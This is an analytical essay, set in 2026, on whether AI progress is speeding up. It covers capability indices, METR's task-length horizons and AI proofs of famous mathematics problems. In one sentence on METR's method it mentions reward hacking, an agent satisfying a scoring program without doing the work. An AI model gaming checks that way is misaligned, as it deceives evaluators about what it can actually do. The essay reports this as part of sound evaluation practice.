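WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on working under such limits. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed. But the result fits Epoch AI's worry about the other three measures, which consist largely of verifiable tasks in programming and mathematics. Other skills may have sped up less, or not at all.

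### Was reasoning the cause?

The timing fits poorly with the view that reasoning models caused the change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the ECI. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before o1 was released. The 90% interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, which is entirely before o1's release.

Part of this mismatch comes from the method, which required the two segments to meet. Such a fit can't include a step, so the bend has to move earlier to make up the height. The two separate lines from the September data cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, about seven months before the first reasoning model. If the real change was a step in September followed by a steeper slope, this method should therefore find a bend roughly in the spring. The same method dated a speed-up in METR's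 time horizon to October 2024.

Models without reasoning training also seem to have improved faster from 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the record barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, at 126.5. Models without reasoning training then gained 11 points in the next twelve months. The reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year looks much less dramatic next to that gain than next to the other models' overall average of 6 points a year. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so progress in the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. Still, something besides long written-out reasoning probably sped up progress in 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, and its data can't separate the effects of these changes.

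The scale used to measure the models may also have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If benchmark designers added more tests of the skills that reasoning models are good at, the index could rise faster even if overall progress did not speed up. METR's time horizon and the mathematics index could share this distortion, since they cover similar skills.

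Simulations give another reason for caution. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations and tested it on artificial data. When the data included a doubling in speed, the detector usually found it within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a break in April 2024 with a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under their threshold of 2.

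Nevertheless, a steeper slope best describes what happened. It appears in METR's time horizon and in two Epoch AI measures, the ECI and the mathematics index, and DeepSeek's pair of models shows that reasoning training can raise scores quickly. The initial jump was real but small, probably equal to between five months and a year of progress. There is less evidence that the slope has kept getting steeper. The record on the ECI rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score.

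### Claude Mythos: a jump or a steeper slope?

In spring 2026, the trend looked like it might be breaking again. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and two months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with very strong hacking abilities. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On the public ECI, outside estimates put it at about 161, roughly on trend.

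Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while the public one depends more on mathematics at the high end. He thought Anthropic's was the better one to watch, because programming and agent skills could start a feedback loop in AI research. But outsiders had produced the public estimate by converting Anthropic's figures, so a difference in tests can't be the whole explanation.

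Much of the difference comes from which models the trend line includes. Anthropic's line includes only its own models, and the company had been behind. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, 2.2 points below the line through every company's best models. A score of 161 for Mythos would be six points higher than Opus 4.6. Catching up accounts for 2.2 of those points, and two months of ordinary progress account for another 2.4. The remaining 1.5 points equal less than six weeks of progress, and Todd had heard that 161 was probably slightly too high. Anthropic made a large jump, but the best AI available from any company rose only slightly above the trend.

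Todd considered four explanations for Anthropic's jump:

- It could be chance, or a company catching up, since a single model says little about a trend.
- Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. This would bring future progress forward, but Anthropic could not keep increasing the size at that rate.
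- The model could have learned general skills of planning and correcting its own errors, which would keep making longer tasks possible at an increasing pace.
- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were now progressing three times as fast.

The first two would produce a one-off jump and the last two a steeper slope. Todd found the first two most plausible but could not rule out the others. His main argument against the fourth was that the tools were not good enough. He trusted an outside estimate that AI made the researchers about 1.6 times as productive more than he trusted their own estimates, which averaged 4 times for Mythos. Research also needs computing power, so making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers also had to build Mythos with the help of earlier, weaker models.

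Todd also named results that would help settle the question. One was Mythos's 80% time horizon on METR's tests, which should be about six hours if the jump on Anthropic's index carried over. METR's figure was 3.1 hours, about half that. Another was whether the next one or two big releases would be above the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line in April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. By late July the newest Claude model, Opus 5, was two points below it. These gaps are weak evidence on their own, because they are well within the normal scatter and the line includes the first two models. But a lasting threefold speed-up would have added about 14 points to the record between April and August, far more than the observed gain.

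Across the industry, Mythos looks like a one-off jump that mostly reflects one company catching up. Progress may still have sped up within Anthropic, especially since, according to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace there had about doubled.

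## The length of tasks that agents can finish

A gain of 14 points a year on the ECI shows that progress sped up, but it doesn't show what an agent can now do. METR's time horizon measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Forecasters rely on it heavily. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The measure is also relevant to the claim that better reasoning makes agents far more useful, because an agent has to get through many steps to finish a long task.

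### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a program to sort data into categories. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

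To find out how long the tasks take people, METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks. METR had no valid timing for 29% of them and used an expert's figure instead. That count comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two statisticians.

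Agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff connect the model to a set of tools and run it six times on each task. They also check for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. The time the agent takes does not count. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

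Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. Suppose the odds halve with each doubling, and a model has even odds on two-hour tasks. Its odds are then 1 to 2 on four-hour tasks, a success rate of 33%, and 1 to 4 on eight-hour tasks, or 20%. On 30-minute tasks they are 4 to 1, or 80%. This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

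A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run for two hours before it breaks down, though people often read it that way. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes another problem. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel.

### Why small gains in reliability matter so much

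METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that early agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. In the simple model behind the earlier 100-step example, each step succeeds independently with probability p, so the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, which falls to 50% when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | Chance of finishing a 200-step job |
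|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 34 | 11 | 2% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 82% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% cuts its errors to a tenth, which lets it finish tasks ten times as long. Task length therefore grows exponentially if developers keep reducing the error rate by a steady percentage. For example, if they halve it at regular intervals, task length doubles at the same intervals.

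The same steady improvement can look like a jump to someone with a particular job to hand over. An agent whose error rate halves four times, from 2% to 0.125% per step, goes from finishing 2% of 200-step jobs to finishing 78%. This takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and just over 14 if it doubles every 3.6 months. A manager who tried the agent at the start would have dismissed it, and might be surprised just over a year later to hear that a competitor had given it the whole job.

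### Where the simple model breaks down

Agents can finish longer tasks if they repair their own mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error. Its horizon, the task length it can finish half the time, is then 693 steps rather than 69. Making a tenth as many errors, without repairing any, would lengthen the horizon by the same amount.

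Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan for a task, so the models only had to carry it out. In models that answered without first writing out their working, earlier mistakes raised the error rate on later steps. When the Chinese model Qwen3 used its thinking mode, its accuracy stayed relatively stable even at the hundredth turn. This is fairly direct evidence that reasoning helps agents with long tasks. But more self-checking doesn't always help, because asking a model to reconsider can also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

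METR's repeated runs show a bigger problem with the simple model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Most failures must therefore come from some part of the particular task that the agent can't do, rather than from random slips. Running the agent again helps on tasks with mixed results but not on those it always fails.

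Ord had proposed the constant-failure pattern for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), comparing agents to radioactive atoms. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis replaced this with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

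P = 0.5^((t / H)^κ)

Here H is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1, as in Ord's version, and falls as tasks get longer when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

The two curves fit the available data about equally well but predict very different success rates on long tasks. For an agent with a horizon of five hours, constant failure implies that it finishes 0.4% of 40-hour tasks, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7 implies 5%. But the Weibull curve implies a shorter length for tasks that the same agent finishes 99% of the time, about 40 seconds compared with four minutes under constant failure. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method.

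The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon gives a rough check on whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, the ratio should be about 3.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes, which is close to that ratio. For Claude Mythos Preview, the horizons were at least 16 hours and 3.1 hours, a ratio above five, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.7 or lower. An agent that often succeeds on two-day jobs may therefore still be unreliable on jobs that take an afternoon.

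A κ below 1 might mean that agents learn a task as they go, or only that some tasks are harder per hour than others. In the second case, average success falls more slowly with length because agents can still finish the easier long tasks after they have stopped finishing the hard ones. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved points towards the second explanation.

### The record from 2019 to spring 2026

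Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of about 3.3 a year. It rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 110 minutes for o3. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes, and improving at logical reasoning and tool use. One would expect reasoning training and agent software to strengthen these abilities. They also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

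The doubling time for task length had shortened by August 2025, when the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But in his essay, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he argued for expecting somewhat slower progress. He had seen good reasons to think that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. Developers did scale it up, and they trained several models with far more computation than GPT-4, but no very large jump followed.

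The exponential shape is not an artefact of the method, because METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. METR also compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic trends, and the exponential fitted far better than the other two. But the comparison only runs to March 2025, so it provides little evidence about the period when reasoning models and agents spread.

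Nguyen and Fithian challenge the idea that every doubling is equally hard. They estimated from data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method, and it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more. The best models crossed the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and early 2025. If the curve is right, their horizons grew faster than their ability in those two years, and the recent doublings required larger gains in ability.

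According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026. The essay forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total computing budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

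At the same time, METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a suite that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, still failed enough tasks for a reasonable estimate. But when a model succeeds on nearly every task, there are few failures from which to locate the 50% point, and the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

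This is why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. METR also tested Mythos Preview that month and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. When it added the model to its chart on 8 May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

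### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and open-ended tasks that no program can score.

The exponential trend held on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month in about seven more months, in 2027. Kwa and colleagues had originally extrapolated that this could take until 2030.

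A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* reported at the start of 2026. The predicted slowdown had not happened, but the doubling time had not clearly shrunk either, as it would if growth were faster than exponential. This is only weak evidence against a takeoff, because the tasks changed between the two estimates and an average over many months can hide a recent change. Still, the chart that people most often cite as evidence of a coming explosion shows fast exponential growth.

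Results on the open-ended tasks were different. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The evaluation-design task is more relevant to takeoff because AI researchers routinely have to decide what to measure and whether a measurement would mean anything.

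Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades can't be turned into a doubling time, because they don't show how much better a design has to be to move from one grade to the next, and METR had only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told *MIT Technology Review* that judgement-heavy tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

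So the update leaves open how quickly agents' judgement will improve, which matters most for a feedback loop. Agents could soon do most of a researcher's job if their judgement lags their programming skill by about a year. If judgement improves more slowly than programming, the agents' horizon on checkable work could pass a month or a year while people still had to choose the projects.

### Can the human times be trusted?

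The new suite has its own weakness, since most of its human times are estimates. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on every task would be very expensive. Cotra acknowledges that the old suite had this problem on a smaller scale, since METR had guessed the times for its longest tasks more often than for its short ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much such errors matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual spread between people, the horizons would shift by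 a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but their growth rate is unchanged. An error can distort the trend only if it gets larger or smaller with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the public data can't rule out. In that case, the times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. If the times for the longest tasks are overestimated, horizons have been growing more slowly than it shows. Because the new suite relies heavily on estimates, I put less weight on its working-week figure than on the old suite's figures of a few hours.

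METR thinks its estimates of how long tasks take people are probably too high for those who know the work. Its contractors start each task without background, as a new employee or freelancer would, while a programmer who had worked on the same code for years might finish much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do such a programmer's full day of work.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

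The more damaging objection is to the choice of tasks. Ord notes that a program could score all of the original tasks, which makes them the kind of work where reinforcement learning is most effective. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, but can quickly do other tasks that would take a person extremely long.

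METR accepts much of this criticism. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and in later work they scored substantially lower when METR judged their whole output instead of relying on automatic scoring. Its main defence is that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons varied widely in length. Horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

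If that defence holds, agents lag on messy work by a fixed amount of time. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is between five and seven doublings behind, or 19 to 24 months at 3.6 months per doubling. People who expect a takeoff can accept that gap and just move their dates back.

But the fixed lag is an assumption, and the first results from real jobs do not clearly support it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A single test at one employer can't show a trend. But the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies and are falling further behind it. A widening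 gap would mean that the 3.6-month doubling time does not apply to the work a feedback loop depends on.

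## Mathematics from 2023 to 2026: a sudden takeoff in one field?

Proving theorems is very different from messy office work. A proof is right or wrong, a computer can check it, and nobody has to wait for a customer or a laboratory. Mathematics was therefore a likely place for reasoning models and agents to cause a takeoff, if they were going to cause one anywhere. In 2026, something that looked very much like a takeoff happened there.

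### From sums to the Riemann hypothesis

The podcaster Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* how quickly complaints about models changed. In 2023 people said that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that they could barely solve any problems in a school competition. In July 2025 models achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although OpenAI's model didn't answer the sixth problem, as its developers discussed with Scientific American.

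Research problems were harder. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions already in the literature, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a newer model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading experts. Reviewers thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*.

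On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the first AI solution to a famous problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI said a model had disproved the central conjecture about the answer. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten long-standing problems, using about $2,000 of computation in total.

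After that the results came monthly. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and on 6 October the company published solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. On 2 December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. A Claude research model constructed an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the proof passed three independent checking programs in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

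### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up without bound while its total energy stays finite.

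Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already worked out the strategy of stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but theirs was not smooth, and fixing this was the remaining step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on the pair's work.

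OpenAI's staff started work on the Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of them had been solved. They had begun training a new model four days earlier. They gave groups of agents every open Millennium problem and some easier problems, and let the agents run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups had to prove that fluid flow stays smooth, and others had to prove the opposite.

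Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, the same question for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them this solution and switched them to a further-trained version of the model. They also had another AI system collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the others. The group that found the proof, 88 hours after the launch, had about 10,000 agents working at once. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or about 13 million per agent, and an OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars.

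So the agents found the mathematical argument, while people chose the problem, noticed which line of work was promising and shifted resources to it.

A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Lean is a programming language in which a theorem and its proof are both written as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove.

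Translating a research proof into Lean used to be so laborious that few mathematicians did it for new work. Now AI does the translating. In September, Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Research mathematics became easy to check partly because of AI, so other fields might become easier to check too.

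### One mathematician and Claude on Riemann

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but improved a related bound while trying.

Alpöge's successful attempt took about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his timeline, which starts with one of the results that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a real case that resembled it. Claude then worked out much of how to apply the method to that case. For a sum of length *X*, for example, it suggested chaining about √*X* theta lifts, constructions that carry highly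 symmetric functions from one setting to another. By Alpöge's account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He released no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
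- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files, and they also passed. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and six kernels accepted that too. Human understanding of the proof is well behind its formal verification. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide for readers written with AI, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

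### A jump, or a threshold?

Hardly anyone expected this. In July, forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still put it around 2035. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

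Benchmark scores climbed fairly steadily while what models could prove changed very abruptly. On FrontierMath, the test on which Todd's forecast failed so badly, the odds of a right answer doubled about five times in the year to the end of 2025, and about four and a half times in the next nine months. Models solved no famous open problem in the first period, but in the second they produced the unit distance result, the ten August results and Navier–Stokes.

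That is what one would expect if capability crossed a threshold. An open problem counts as solved only when the proof is complete, so a model that can find nine-tenths of a proof looks the same as one that can find none of it. The first non-stop Atlantic flight crossed a similar threshold.

Mathematics also has a large backlog of open problems. Suppose a company has a list of 4,000 whose difficulty follows a bell curve, and each model it releases is half a standard deviation better than the last. If the first model's ability is 3.3 standard deviations below the difficulty of the average problem, it solves about 2 of them. The next four models solve 10, 43, 144 and 387. An observer would see a surge in solved problems, although the models improved by the same amount with each release.

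The last figure is close to what happened in October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 with results. (Williams counts 706 results.) The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. I chose the bell curve to end near 372, so the match is no evidence that the curve is right, but giving later models the same 4,000 problems could test the idea. If the example's steady gains continued, the next three models would solve about 850, 1,530 and 2,320 of them, multiplying the total by about 2.2, then 1.8, then 1.5, whereas a real jump would break this pattern of shrinking multiples.

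Companies also spent far more on some of these problems than on others. The ten August results needed about $2,000 of computation in total, and Navier–Stokes needed perhaps a thousand times as much. If spending had stayed at the August level, Navier–Stokes might still be open. But higher spending can't explain the October results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent, and Leech and colleagues put the cost of each very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI paid between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution, which is little compared with a mathematician's salary.

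A smaller jump may have happened as well. OpenAI reports a "step change" in the performance of the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, but published no benchmark scores that would show its size. FrontierMath can't settle the question, because a score of 94% leaves little room to measure further gains. Claude's failure on the Riemann hypothesis in August and success in November aren't directly comparable, because the second attempt could build on Alpöge's ideas and a result from OpenAI's October release. I think fast, fairly steady improvement crossing a threshold explains most of what happened in 2026, and that the evidence for a jump in the underlying ability is weak.

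Some of these results helped produce others. The solution for fluids without viscosity helped with Navier–Stokes, and an October result helped with Riemann. Mathematics has always grown this way, though more slowly. This differs from the loop in the takeoff argument, because proving a theorem does not by itself make the next model better at mathematics.

### Scoring a prediction from early 2025

Few forecasts anticipated this pattern as well as *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay Epoch AI published around early 2025. It argues that reinforcement learning should work best where a computer can easily check answers and the model has already read a lot of relevant text. Epoch AI expected AI to become superhuman at these "pure reasoning tasks" while its performance on most economically valuable work lagged behind.

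The essay gave about a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI could prove arbitrary theorems autonomously and better than top mathematicians. To meet this standard, the AI would have to look for a proof or disproof of any given mathematical statement and be right within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could be.

Nobody has held that contest, but I think the prediction came true more than a year early. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Most of the solutions took one agent a single attempt and about three hours of ordinary computing. No individual mathematician could come close to that in a month. The Riemann proof matters less here because the essay required the AI to work alone.

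The predicted lag is harder to judge. Epoch AI expected reliable agents for operating a computer to arrive significantly later than high-quality reasoning, and that looks right so far. METR found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight than for mathematics, and no model met the standard of an employee in Hong's test. But the companies' revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, which counts against the view that economically valuable abilities would trail. Programming probably accounts for a good part of that growth, because it is both valuable and fairly easy to check.

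Epoch AI also predicted that reasoning models would not automate all of AI research within the next few years, because much of that research needs feedback from experiments. This prediction matters most for a takeoff, but it is too early to tell whether it was right.

### Patel's argument and Ord's objection

Patel thinks this last prediction will fail. A week before the Riemann announcement, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. His main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at.

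Patel argues that mathematicians want to understand things and often care about a conjecture mainly because it might lead to new theory. AI companies want models that are smarter or cheaper to train, and will use a method that nobody understands. Trying thousands of small changes to a training recipe could therefore be enormously valuable, even though settling thousands of small conjectures does little for mathematics. Models would need persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, both of which they have shown in mathematics.

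His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Several had already identified its key mechanism, attention, as a better way to pass information along a text. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that combined known ideas might have found it. But the right combination is easy to pick out in hindsight. The example would be stronger if we knew how many equally plausible combinations from 2015 would have failed, and how much work it would have taken to try them all.

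In August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, the philosopher Toby Ord objected in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of mathematics, and deciding what to prove is another. There are more mathematical statements that fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but could not tell which were interesting, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. People somehow go almost straight to the good questions. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do the same, and no good benchmark or automatic reward for training it to.

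He also calculates that a yes-or-no question contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it, so by this measure finding the question can be most of the work. I don't find this persuasive, because bits measure how specific a statement is and not how hard it is to settle, and the last bit of the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years.

Ord's other example is the invention of whole fields. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved space and higher dimensions to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may therefore be evidence against Ord, but it is so long and rough that Williams thinks nobody can tell yet.

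Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without any ability to ask powerful questions. Moreover, AI researchers already know their main question, which is whether a given change makes the model better.

That is a good reply to Ord's point about mathematics, but I think it is a weaker reply to the same point about AI research. Even with a fixed goal, researchers have to choose from a practically unlimited number of changes to try, and each trial uses computing power. They also have to decide what "better" means and how to measure it. Models did badly at this in METR's November tests of evaluation design.

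The models do more than find counterexamples. Most of the October results were general proofs, and Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372, or 21%, as counterexamples. Still, Patel concedes that progress has leaned towards the most checkable parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples, and several of the famous results fit this pattern, including those on unit distance and the invariant subspace problem.

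### Which parts of AI research are as checkable as a proof?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to the Riemann proof by warning that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. AI research tasks vary a lot in how definitely they can be tested. The times below are rough.

| Work | How to check it | Time for one check | What a good result leaves open |
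|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about an algorithm | Run the proof through Lean | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem is useful |
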